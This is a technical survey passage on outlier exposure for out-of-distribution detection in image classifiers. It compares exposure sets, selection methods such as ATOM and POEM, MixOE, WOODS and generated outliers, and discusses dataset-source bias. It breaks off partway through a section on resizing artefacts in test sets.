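*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared three exposure sets for CIFAR-100 classifiers: SVHN, CIFAR-10 and a generated near set. For the near set, the researchers trained an image generator to produce pictures that look like CIFAR-100 images but belong to none of its classes. They used an ensemble, a group of separately trained classifiers, to judge whether a picture belonged to a class. They treated disagreement among the classifiers as a sign of new content, and discarded pictures with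 too little or too much disagreement.

These are the AUROCs for one of their two networks, a Wide ResNet. The columns are test sets, and a dash marks a set that the network had already seen as outliers:

| Exposure set | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 80.5% | 81.8% |
| SVHN | – | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | – | 83.0% |
| Generated near set | 87.2% | 84.3% | 85.6% |

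The generated set did best on every test with both the first network and the second, a ResNet-50. Classification accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with each exposure set.

The evidence is weaker for natural outliers. On Tiny ImageNet, the only test set that none of the networks had been trained on, exposure to CIFAR-10 beat exposure to house numbers by 0.2 points with the Wide ResNet and 3.1 points with the ResNet-50. The generated images also aren't natural photographs. In the ImageNet versions that Mukhoti and colleagues inspected, patches from the original classes were arranged so oddly that the pictures were unrecognisable. The comparison also left out a broad web collection, so it doesn't show whether a near set would beat a varied one.

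### 80 Million Tiny Images

The web collection used for the CIFAR results was unusually well suited to them. To build it, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman searched seven image search engines for every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a database of English words (*80 million tiny images*, 2008). They collected 97 million images in eight months. After they removed blank images and duplicates within each noun, 79,302,017 images remained for 75,062 nouns, with at most 3,000 per noun. They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels.

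CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of Tiny Images, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. A CIFAR classifier exposed to Tiny Images therefore sees outliers that came from the same search engines as its training images and were shrunk to the same size. The network can't easily distinguish the outliers by their source, so it has to rely more on what the images show. When the outliers come from a different source, the model tends to overfit the covariate shift between the two collections, according to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

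The shared source also has drawbacks. Removing the CIFAR images from the exposure set still leaves other pictures of cats and trucks. The formula for the ideal output suggests that a little overlap does little harm. If 1% of the exposure set looks just like CIFAR-10's training data, the density ratio for those images is about 100, and with λ = 0.5 the ideal confidence in a clear image is still 99.6%. At 10% overlap, it is 95.7%.

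Overlap could matter more for CIFAR-100, because five of its classes are baby, boy, girl, man and woman. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) quote an estimate by the collection's creators that 23% of its images contain people. Many of those images may look quite unlike CIFAR-100's pictures of people, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't report results by class, so the size of any effect is unknown.

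The collection also overlaps with the subjects of the test outliers. It covers scenes such as streets and beaches as well as objects, and CIFAR-100's classes came from it. The network therefore probably trained on many of the subjects in the test images, though not on the images themselves. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier may have seen other pictures of beavers before it was tested on CIFAR-100's beavers.

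#### Withdrawal and replacement

Prabhu and Birhane's audit found that 80 Million Tiny Images had inherited racist and misogynistic slurs from WordNet as image labels. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the same racial slur, and that the collection also contained pornographic content, including photographs taken without the subjects' consent.

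Torralba, Fergus and Freeman withdrew the collection at the end of June 2020. In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), they attributed the offensive material to the automated gathering of images using nouns from WordNet. They said the collection was too large, and the images too small, for manual inspection to guarantee the removal of all such material, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) treats the case as an example of the limits of relying on ever larger data sets.

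Outlier exposure doesn't use the labels of its outliers, so the slurs among those labels played no direct part in training these classifiers. But the classifiers were still trained on the photographs, which raise the problem of consent however they are labeled.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a cleaned subset called 300K Random Images in *outlier exposure*, the code repository for their method. They removed images from the CIFAR classes and from the scene classes of Places and LSUN (another collection of scenes), along with images that had what they call divisive metadata. The subset is six times as large as the set of 50,000 images that had worked almost as well as the larger sample. Removing these classes makes the tests on CIFAR-100 and scenes more convincing, because the training outliers should no longer show the same subjects as the test outliers.

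In 2022, one group still trained on the original collection so that its results would be comparable with earlier work. Copies remain available online, according to *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, a documentation page for the OOD detection library PyTorch-OOD. The library's worked example for CIFAR-10, *Outlier Exposure*, uses the cleaned subset instead.

### When a few outliers are enough

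Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that a few hundred outliers, and sometimes a single one, could be enough for a different task. In their main tests, one class counts as normal and all the others in the data set are anomalies. For example, a detector might train on aeroplanes and then have to flag cars, birds and ships. The researchers repeated the test with each class as the normal one and averaged the AUROCs.

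They compared two ways of using the outliers. One was an ordinary classifier that labels each image normal or outlier. The other, hypersphere classification, pulls the features of normal images towards a central point and pushes outliers' features away. If φ(x) is the list of features for image x, the loss is ‖φ(x)‖² for a normal image and −ln(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)) for an outlier. The anomaly score is the squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x)‖².

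On 30 ImageNet classes, the best earlier method without pretraining reached 91.6%. The ordinary classifier reached 97.7% with the full exposure set, which is ImageNet-22K without the ImageNet-1K classes. About 256 random images from that set were enough for it to exceed 91.6%.

Liznerski and colleagues then reduced the exposure set to one image. On ten ImageNet classes, hypersphere classification averaged 79.3% with the best single outlier they could find for each class, about as well as it did with 32 random outliers. The ordinary classifier averaged 75.5% with its best single outliers and 26.3% with its worst, far below chance. The search for these images used the test results, so the experiment shows how much one image can help a detector, but not how to choose that image in practice.

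Variety also mattered less than in the multi-class tests. When the outliers came from CIFAR-100, performance rose with the number of outlier classes, but one class already worked well. A network trained to distinguish cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that aren't cars, even though the test contained no beavers.

#### Whether the findings conflict

The detector in these tests has an easier task than a multi-class classifier trained with outlier exposure. It has to recognise one fairly uniform kind of image, and a few examples of other things may be enough to indicate which features matter. A CIFAR-100 classifier has to distinguish a hundred classes with high confidence and give low confidence on everything else, and a feature that rules out one known class may be typical of another.

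Liznerski and colleagues tested part of this explanation by reversing the task, treating all classes but one as normal and the remaining class as the anomaly. The detectors then needed more outliers to perform well, as expected if varied normal data makes the task harder. These detectors still ignored the differences between the normal classes, so the experiment doesn't fully reproduce multi-class OOD detection.

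The two papers also use different standards for how many outliers are enough. Liznerski and colleagues beat earlier methods with 256 outliers, although the full set did better. With 50,000 images, Hendrycks and colleagues came close to the result they got with a much larger sample. These figures don't contradict each other, because neither is a minimum for the other task. In both papers, the first outliers help most. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the first ten classes account for roughly three quarters of the AUPR gain from 50 classes, if the 59.2% baseline is comparable.

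The papers differ more on near outliers. Liznerski and colleagues examined single images and found that those with colours similar to the normal class were more often among the worst for training. Mukhoti and colleagues, however, got their best results from a set of near outliers. A single near image may teach the network little about the many other ways an image can be unfamiliar, whereas a large set of them can force it to learn finer distinctions.

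Random natural images also have limits when only one class is normal. A network learns little from them about defects such as a scratch on a screw. On MVTec-AD, a set of photos of manufactured objects with and without defects, adding more ImageNet outliers made little difference. With the full set of outliers, hypersphere classification scored around 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, compared with about 99% for a leading specialised method.

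### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A controlled comparison in *RODEO* (2025) points to the same limit. RODEO is a method for training outlier detectors that also resist deliberately altered images. Its researchers compared Gaussian noise, a fixed set of ImageNet pictures, and outliers generated to suit each kind of training data. These are some of the AUROCs on unaltered images:

| Training data | Gaussian noise | ImageNet | Generated to suit the data |
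|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4% | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| MNIST | 60.1% | 90.0% | 99.4% |
| MVTec-AD | 41.9% | 64.6% | 61.5% |
| Head CT scans | 59.0% | 61.8% | 87.3% |
| Brain MRI scans | 45.3% | 69.3% | 76.3% |

Ordinary photographs worked as well as purpose-made outliers for the two CIFAR sets, but they were barely better than noise for head scans. They are therefore a much better default for a classifier of everyday objects than for a medical one.

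Even for everyday objects, a natural exposure set doesn't help with every outlier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with exposure to TIN-597, a set of small pictures from 597 ImageNet classes. Exposure improved detection on most test sets with new classes but not on MNIST's handwritten digits. Natural images had helped a classifier trained on MNIST in the earlier experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, but that result doesn't imply that they help when the digits are the outliers. According to the 2025 paper, training a network to make low-confidence predictions on so many inputs can also reduce its accuracy on known objects under covariate shift.

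*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2026), the paper that introduced RecOE, tested a shared source at a larger scale, using 100 ImageNet-1K classes for training and 800 others as the exposure set. Ordinary outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 85.8% and an FPR95 of 69.2%. RecOE improved FPR95 to 63.6% but worsened AUROC to 80.8%. The paper didn't test the same 100 classes with outliers from another source, so its results don't show how much the shared source matters.

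Some applications have no large, varied exposure set. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting industrial faults from the sound of a machine. Recordings of working machines are plentiful, but faults are rare and recordings of many different faults are hard to collect. The paper therefore calls for detectors that can be trained with however many outliers are available, including none.

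## Selecting, cleaning and generating outliers

In outlier exposure, the gradient on each logit is p_i − 1/k, which is close to zero once the network's prediction is nearly uniform. An easy outlier soon reaches that point and then adds little to training. Concentrating on images for which the network's predictions are still far from uniform can make better use of a large exposure set.

### Choosing hard outliers

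Hendrycks and colleagues tried online hard example mining, which gives more weight to the outliers that the network currently handles worst. This improved detection of the hardest test anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise and other images without realistic local detail. They gave no figures, but concluded that training a detector on hard examples alone is not enough.

#### ATOM

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, built the selection into every epoch. Their network has a reject class, and the probability of that class is an image's OOD score. Before each epoch, the training program does the following:

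1. It draws 400,000 random images from the exposure set.
2. It sorts them by OOD score, so that the outliers that look most normal to the network come first.
3. It skips a fraction q of the list and trains on the next 100,000 images.

For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues set q to 0.125, which skips the 50,000 hardest images. For CIFAR-100, they set it to 0.5. They chose both values using validation images from 80 Million Tiny Images, which was also the exposure set.

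ATOM also makes small adversarial changes to half of the outliers, designed to make the network mistake them for normal images. To isolate the effect of selection, Chen and colleagues ran the same training with randomly chosen outliers. Selection lowered FPR95 (here the share of outliers accepted as normal) from 2.7% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.5% to 32.3% on CIFAR-100. With ordinary outlier exposure, FPR95 was 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 49.2% on CIFAR-100.

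The results for different values of q show why the method skips the hardest images:

| q | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 44.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.125 | 1.7% | 26.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 32.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 32.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.75 | 5.4% | 38.6% | 2.9% |

Tiny Images contains near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures, and these come first in the sorted list because they look normal. Training on them as outliers makes the network less confident about its own classes. SVHN's house numbers have few lookalikes in Tiny Images, so the hardest outliers work best for SVHN. The right q therefore depends on how clean the exposure set is, and is difficult to find in advance. On CIFAR-100, the q chosen by validation did worse on the test outliers than 0.125.

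A cleaner source helped almost as much as selection did. When Chen and colleagues replaced Tiny Images with shrunken ImageNet pictures, which have far fewer near-duplicates, q = 0 became the best setting and FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 32.3% to 15.5%.

The largest gains came on test outliers that an attacker had altered slightly to look normal to the detector. Such changes raised the FPR95 of ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 from 3.7% to 99.9%. ATOM had an FPR95 of 20.6%, compared with 44.3% for the same adversarial training with random outliers.

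#### POEM

A network that picks its own hard examples relies on its current idea of where normal images end, which may be wrong. Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, addressed this by taking the uncertainty of that boundary into account. They add a second output to the classifier, f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the image's feature list and w is a list of weights. A positive f means that the image is probably an outlier, and the selection rule prefers images with a high boundary score:

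G(x) = −|f(x)|

Suppose three outliers have f values of 3, 0.2 and −2, which correspond to outlier probabilities of 95%, 55% and 12%. Their boundary scores are −3, −0.2 and −2, so POEM picks the second. ATOM with q = 0 would pick the third, which looks most normal and might be a near-duplicate of a training image.

POEM keeps a probability distribution over possible values of w and draws one at random before each epoch, a technique known as Thompson sampling. It then selects the 50,000 images with the highest boundary scores from 400,000 candidates, trains on them with the energy loss, and updates the distribution. While w is uncertain, different draws lead to different selections, so training also includes images that a single best estimate would exclude.

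With the energy loss and random outliers, FPR95 was 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and 19.3% on CIFAR-100. POEM, which uses the same loss but selects its outliers, lowered it to 2.5% and 15.1%. Tripling the number of random outliers barely changed the CIFAR-100 result, so the gain came from which images the network was trained on. POEM took 10.3 hours to train, compared with 5.0 hours for the energy loss with the original number of random outliers.

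ATOM's selection rule, without the adversarial changes, scored 4.4% and 20.0% in the same tests. But that version uses a reject class instead of the energy loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much Thompson sampling contributes.

The test outliers for both ATOM and POEM were house numbers, textures and scenes. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well either method detects near outliers, the images that a tighter boundary should help with most.

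### Mixing outliers with training images

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) tested near outliers directly. They trained classifiers on some kinds of aircraft, car, butterfly or bird and held out other kinds as test outliers. The car classifier, for instance, learned 150 classes and had to flag cars from 46 others. They drew the exposure set from WebVision, a collection of web images, after removing 491,000 pictures related to any of the four subjects.

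Ordinary outlier exposure didn't help here, and a map of the network's features suggested a reason. The web images surrounded the region containing plainly different objects, but many of the held-out classes lay close to the known classes or among them.

The researchers' method, MixOE, fills this gap with blends. It combines a training image and an outlier in proportions m and 1 − m, either by averaging their pixels or by pasting a piece of one into the other. The target for the blend changes in the same proportion:

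target = m × (correct label) + (1 − m) × U

U is again the uniform distribution, so the target confidence for the correct class is m + (1 − m)/k. With 150 classes, a blend that is 60% training image has a target of 60.3%. Because training draws a new m each time, the network learns to lower its confidence gradually as an image becomes less like a known class.

The table shows the share of held-out kinds that each detector caught while accepting 95% of normal images, averaged over three choices of held-out classes. MixOE is the cut-and-paste version:

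| Training set | No outliers | Outlier exposure | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21.4% | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Cars | 56.1% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| Butterflies | 32.8% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Birds | 22.4% | 21.4% | 26.7% |

For aircraft, cars and birds, training on selected hard outliers worked slightly worse than training on random ones. Selection can't supply outliers near the known classes if the available images include none. Outlier exposure worked well on plainly different objects, such as cars shown to the bird classifier. MixOE was roughly comparable on these, though weaker for birds.

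MixOE also raised classification accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on average, while outlier exposure lowered it by 0.3. The researchers suggest that blends close to a known class act as extra training data, which would matter for data sets with only tens of images per class. Blending training images with one another also helped on the held-out kinds, but less than MixOE. Even with MixOE, the aircraft and bird detectors missed more than two thirds of the new kinds.

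### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A deployed classifier receives images that can include the outliers it needs to detect. Researchers call these incoming images wild data. Wild data takes almost no effort to collect, but most of it is normal and nobody has labelled the outliers.

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, model wild data as a mixture:

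P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

where π is the share of outliers. Their method, WOODS, trains the detector to accept as few wild images as possible, subject to two limits. It may reject at most about 5% of the labelled training images, and its classification loss may not exceed twice that of the original classifier.

Suppose the stream contains 900 normal images and 100 outliers. A detector that rejects 5% of the normal images and 20% of the outliers accepts 855 + 80 = 935 images. If it rejects 80% of the outliers instead, it accepts 855 + 20 = 875. Since the first limit prevents the detector from rejecting many more normal images, the detector can lower the total further only by rejecting more outliers. Training therefore doesn't require knowing which wild images are outliers, or the value of π.

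WOODS uses the energy score with a cut-off at zero and replaces the count of accepted images with a smooth approximation. Whenever the network breaks one of the limits, WOODS increases the penalty for doing so.

#### What the mixture has to look like

The argument requires the normal wild images to follow the same distribution as the labelled ones. If the deployed camera produces blurrier pictures, the detector can lower its loss by rejecting all the blurry ones, because the limit on rejections covers only labelled images. The outliers must also resemble those that will arrive later, and there must be enough of them, because the bound on the extra error in the paper's theorem grows in proportion to 1/π.

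The main experiment met these conditions by design. For each test set, Katz-Samuels and colleagues trained the network on a mixture of held-back CIFAR-100 images and 10% outliers from the same source as the test outliers. The network that had to detect house numbers, for example, trained on a mixture that contained house numbers. Average FPR95 over five test sets was 11.5% for WOODS and 18.9% for outlier exposure on the same mixture, compared with 79.9% for MSP without wild data.

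Outlier exposure did fairly well despite treating every wild image as an outlier, and the formula for its ideal output helps explain why. With π = 0.1, the density ratio for a typical normal image is 1/0.9, or 1.11. With λ = 0.5 and 100 classes, the ideal confidence for a clear image is then about 69%, far above the 1% for an outlier that never occurs among normal images. Contamination therefore lowers confidence on normal images but can still leave them ranked above outliers. It also reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 71.7%, whereas WOODS kept it at 74.8%.

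A second experiment took the wild outliers from 300K Random Images, the cleaned subset of Tiny Images, and kept the same five test sets. These are the average FPR95 values, again the share of outliers accepted:

| Outliers in the mixture | Outlier exposure | Energy loss | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.4% | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| 10% | 73.6% | 62.7% | 54.3% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 51.8% | 47.9% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 46.6% |

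With 10% outliers, WOODS went from 11.5% to 54.3% when the wild outliers no longer came from the test source. Its advantage over the other losses disappeared when the exposure set was clean. WOODS is therefore useful for contaminated data, but most of its reported performance came from training on outliers like those in the test. The researchers also tuned it on a validation set of known outliers, which might not be available in deployment.

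Later work has kept the easier design. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same mixtures with 10% outliers and tests on outliers from the same source. The plant-disease study *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* built its wild set from unlabelled plant pictures and part of ImageNet-O, and calls learning from such data the most realistic setting it examined. ImageNet-O's photographs of unrelated objects may still differ a good deal from the pictures a farmer would send.

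*C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead handles contamination by clustering the wild images and weighting each one in the outlier loss, with high weights for probable outliers and low weights for probable normal images. It updates the weights during training. If the weights are accurate, the normal images no longer train the network to be less confident on its own classes. That presumably requires the outliers to form separate clusters in the network's features, which is least likely for near outliers. Lan and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on real and simulated mixtures.

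### Generating outliers

When no suitable outliers exist, a model can generate them. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a method by Kimin Lee and colleagues that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, makes images while another is trained to tell them from real ones. The method steers the generator towards images near the classifier's decision boundary.

On CIFAR-10, training the classifier with the GAN raised FPR95, the rate of false alarms on normal images, from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained classifier on natural outliers cut it to 11.8%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 66.6% without the GAN, 66.2% with it and 49.0% after fine-tuning on natural outliers. The GAN did raise AUROC by about two points on both data sets, but natural images were clearly the better source of outliers in 2018.

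#### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, make far more realistic pictures. *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (Gao, He and Pu, 2024) uses one called Stable Diffusion. The method finds the training images whose features lie farthest from their neighbours, samples new feature lists around those points, and keeps the most isolated. These guide Stable Diffusion in generating outliers, which the method uses for training in the model's compressed internal form, without producing the final pictures. One added loss pushes the features of normal images and outliers apart, and another preserves classification accuracy by training the classifier to imitate a stronger one.

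The method lowered average FPR95 over six test sets from 26.0% with MSP to 17.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 57.9% to 51.3% on CIFAR-100. A simple nearest-neighbour detector that used no outliers scored 52.4% on CIFAR-100, and the difference is within the variation between runs. With CIFAR-10 as the near test set for the CIFAR-100 classifier, the method accepted slightly more outliers than MSP did. Gao and colleagues compared the method with other generated outliers but not with natural ones in these tests.

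#### Adversarially altered outliers

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, return to GAN images but make them harder. They generate about 10,000 outliers with a GAN trained only on the CIFAR images, then change every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that lowers the energy E:

x̂ = x − ε sign(∇E(x))

Low energy is a sign of a normal image, so the altered outlier looks more familiar to the detector even though people see no such resemblance. The network then trains on it with the usual uniform target. These are the FPR95 values for the energy score, averaged over eight test sets:

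| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 47.5% |
| GAN images | 28.9% | 42.4% |
| GAN images with random noise | 16.3% | 31.2% |
| GAN images with adversarial changes | 16.0% | 24.7% |

Random noise accounts for nearly all of the improvement over plain GAN images on CIFAR-10 and almost two thirds of it on CIFAR-100. Two of the eight test sets consist of noise, which may favour networks trained on noisy images. The adversarial direction clearly helps on CIFAR-100, but accuracy is 0.7 points lower than with ordinary training. Stronger attacks, which search for the change in several steps, worked less well. Botschen and colleagues left natural outliers to future work, so the row for plain GAN images does not show how the method compares with training on natural outliers.

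#### Outliers made from training images

*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) presents ASCOOD, a method that makes outliers from the training images, without an outside collection or a generator. It calculates the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the pixels, then adds a large multiple of that gradient to the image. The gradient is strongest on the object, so in a photo of a bird this destroys the bird but leaves most of the background. It also raises the bird logit, so the classifier would confidently label the image as a bird even though no bird is recognisable. Training then teaches the network to be unsure about such images.

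The gradient's direction matters. On held-out kinds of car, FPR95 was 40.8% when Regmi added the gradient, 60.2% when he subtracted it, and 63.8% when he shuffled the object's pixels instead.

The next table compares ASCOOD with methods that use natural outliers. The figures are FPR95, with false alarms counted on normal images:

| Training set and test | MSP | Outlier exposure | MixOE | ASCOOD |
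|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, held-out kinds | 63.8% | 56.8% | 70.6% | 47.9% |
| Cars, held-out kinds | 58.2% | 60.3% | 42.0% | 40.8% |
| Waterbirds, familiar backgrounds | 60.4% | 33.3% | 42.1% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10, far outliers | 29.9% | 19.5% | 52.1% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-100, far outliers | 57.5% | 46.8% | 68.8% | 29.9% |

Waterbirds contains land and water birds, mostly in front of matching scenery. Its test outliers show that scenery without the birds. Training outliers that keep the background but remove the object suit this test well because they teach the network that water alone isn't evidence of a waterbird. In the table, MixOE also did worse than plain MSP on aircraft and both CIFAR sets, so its benefits don't always carry over to other data.

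### Whether generated outliers now match natural ones

ASCOOD beat exposure to natural outliers on every test in the table, but it also standardises each image's features, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which curbs overconfidence. Without this step, the same generated outliers gave an FPR95 of 54.9% on cars and 55.2% on aircraft, much closer to the 60.3% and 56.8% of outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, a version with shuffled pixels and a different normalisation scored 40.8%, against 46.8% for natural outliers. Regmi doesn't report results for natural outliers combined with standardised features, so part of ASCOOD's advantage may come from the standardisation.

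The natural outliers also had little variety in some of these tests, although earlier experiments had found that variety makes an exposure set much more useful. The Waterbirds network, for example, trained with pictures of cars as outliers.

For far outliers and small photographs, the evidence suggests that generated images now work about as well as natural ones. In the controlled comparison in *RODEO*, ImageNet pictures and generated outliers tied on both CIFAR sets. The case for generated outliers is stronger where ordinary photographs help little, as with medical scans, familiar backgrounds and new kinds within a narrow subject. Even there, natural images can be useful when mixed with training images, as in MixOE, which came within about one point of ASCOOD on cars.

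The question remains open for larger and more varied classifiers. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Regmi measured an average FPR95 of 47.0% for the energy score without outliers, 36.0% with full pictures from Stable Diffusion (Dream-OOD) and 23.1% with ASCOOD. CIDER, which reshapes the features and uses no outliers, reached 31.0%. Regmi did not include a network trained with a broad set of natural images as outliers.

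## How the source of an image shows in its low-level statistics

Outliers, whether photographed or generated by a model, usually come from a different source than the training images. The source can show in an image's low-level statistics, which are local pixel properties, such as colour, smoothness, noise and compression traces, that don't depend on the object shown. A network can then use these properties to separate training images from outliers without learning anything about objects, and can score highly on a test built from two sources.

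### How image collections come to differ

Image collections differ because people gather them from different places. Among the large collections that Liu and He (2024) compare in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, YFCC consists of photographs that users uploaded to Flickr, WIT comes from Wikipedia, and DataComp comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, use the term selection bias for the overrepresentation of certain kinds of picture in a collection, and capture bias for photographers' habits in framing an object. When they compared cars from five collections, they found that Caltech-101 mostly showed side views, ImageNet had a high share of racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

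Tiny ImageNet's pictures are cropped around the labelled object, so the object fills more of the frame than in an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues cropped the ImageNet test outliers for the Tiny ImageNet classifier in the same way where they could, which removed one clue to the images' source.

Cameras and software also leave traces in an image. Cameras differ in how they render colour and in their sensor noise. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and strong compression can leave visible edges between the blocks.

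Resizing leaves traces too. When a program shrinks a picture from 256 to 32 pixels square, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones. A good resizing filter averages them, so a patch of black and white gravel becomes an even grey. If the program instead copies one of the 64 pixels, the gravel becomes black and white speckle.

### Experiments in naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros tested how recognisable image collections are with a game they called Name That Dataset. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 collections to identify which collection an image came from. On new images it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

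Some of this success reflects obvious differences in subject, since some collections contained mostly scenes and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier identified the right collection for 61% of these pictures, compared with 20% for guessing.

Liu and He repeated the game with a modern network and much larger collections that were intended to be varied. They trained the network on a million images each from YFCC, DataComp and CC, a set of captioned pictures from across the internet. It identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% across all 20 combinations of three collections chosen from six. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4% on the original three. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who had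 unlimited time to browse labelled examples, averaged 45.4%.

Memorising individual images can't explain these results. When Liu and He randomly split YFCC into three fake datasets, a network could learn to label the training images perfectly, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, which is chance level.

To find out whether the network relied on low-level traces, they altered all the training and validation images in one way at a time and trained it again. The table shows the strongest version of each change:

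| Change to every image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Random colour changes | 80.2% |
| Blur | 78.1% |
| Added noise | 75.1% |
| Shrinking to 32 by 32 pixels | 68.4% |

Liu and He conclude that low-level traces are not the main factor. The human volunteers' comments also suggest that content matters, since they associated DataComp with products on white backgrounds, and YFCC with people and scenery. But each change removes only some of the traces. Noise can hide compression marks while leaving the average colour much the same, and colour changes leave sharpness intact. The experiment therefore shows that the network doesn't depend on any one of these traces, but it doesn't show how much the network gains from all of them together. The last row is the most relevant to classifiers of small images. Even at CIFAR's resolution, the network was right about twice as often as it would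 have been by guessing.

### How source differences affect training

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to separate two collections while it learns its ordinary task. The density-ratio formula implies that the classifier can use any difference between the collections to separate them.

A classifier could use compression marks as a shortcut for identifying outliers, just as one classifier memorised the noise pattern when its outliers were noisy copies of training images. If every outlier were heavily compressed and no training image were, the network might also give low-confidence predictions for compressed photographs of animals it was trained to classify.

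In an experiment on text, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a language model to predict newspaper text from Penn Treebank one character at a time, and used Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2 as outliers. Before training, they converted the articles to lower case and removed every character that doesn't occur in Penn Treebank, because a single capital letter or unusual symbol could otherwise have identified a passage as an outlier. With the processed text, outlier exposure raised the model's average AUROC from 77.5% to 86.3%.

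Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such easy cues explain why their text detectors were weaker without preprocessing. They give no scores for unprocessed text and did not examine which cues the networks used, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

Torralba and Efros described a related weakness in object detectors, which they called negative set bias. A car detector learns from pictures of cars and a sample of pictures without cars, but a sample from one collection may not represent the full range of non-car pictures. They trained detectors on one collection and tested them with non-car pictures from six. For three popular collections, performance fell by about 20%, which suggests that the detectors mistook some unfamiliar backgrounds for cars. An exposure set has the same role as the sample of non-car pictures, so it can also be too narrow.

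### Tests that don't require recognising objects

In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue that a detector should flag only semantic shift. In their view, what counts as an anomaly depends on what the classifier is for. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should recognise the bed wherever it stands. The object classifier should also cope with a new camera or compression level, so flagging either would be a mistake. Tests that take normal images from one collection and outliers from another can reward this mistake.

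To show how little these tests require, Ahmed and Courville built a detector that considers one pixel at a time. For each colour channel, they fitted a mixture of three Gaussians (bell curves) to the pixel values in CIFAR-10. They then scored each image by its likelihood under this model, which contains no information about edges or shapes. The table gives average precision, the approximation to AUPR, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data:

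| Outliers | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN scenes | 99.2% |

The LSUN and Tiny ImageNet test sets normally have 10,000 images each, the same number as CIFAR-10's, so chance level was probably about 50%. The model did poorly only on cropped LSUN, which consists largely of patches with uniform colour and texture. These patches are easy to detect by other means. When Ahmed and Courville scored images by total edge strength, average precision on this set was about 87.5%.

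They recommend testing with normal images and outliers from the same collection. For CIFAR-10, they trained on nine classes, used the tenth as the outlier, and repeated this for every class. Chance level is 10%, because one test image in ten is an outlier. The pixel model scored 11.2% on average and MSP scored 34.9%. The classifier's confidence therefore carries information about new classes, but detecting them is far harder than the scores near 99% suggest.

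Taking all the images from one collection doesn't remove every clue. Ahmed and Courville also proposed tests with related ImageNet classes, and noticed that ringneck snakes mostly appear in people's hands and race cars on race tracks. They recommend holding out each class in turn, so that the result depends less on the quirks of any one class.

#### Resizing artefacts in LSUN and ImageNet

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found a fault in two of the most popular test sets, the resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet that Liang and colleagues had released. An incorrect resizing procedure had added artificial noise to the pictures. To measure the effect, Tack and colleagues used the total variation of an image, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

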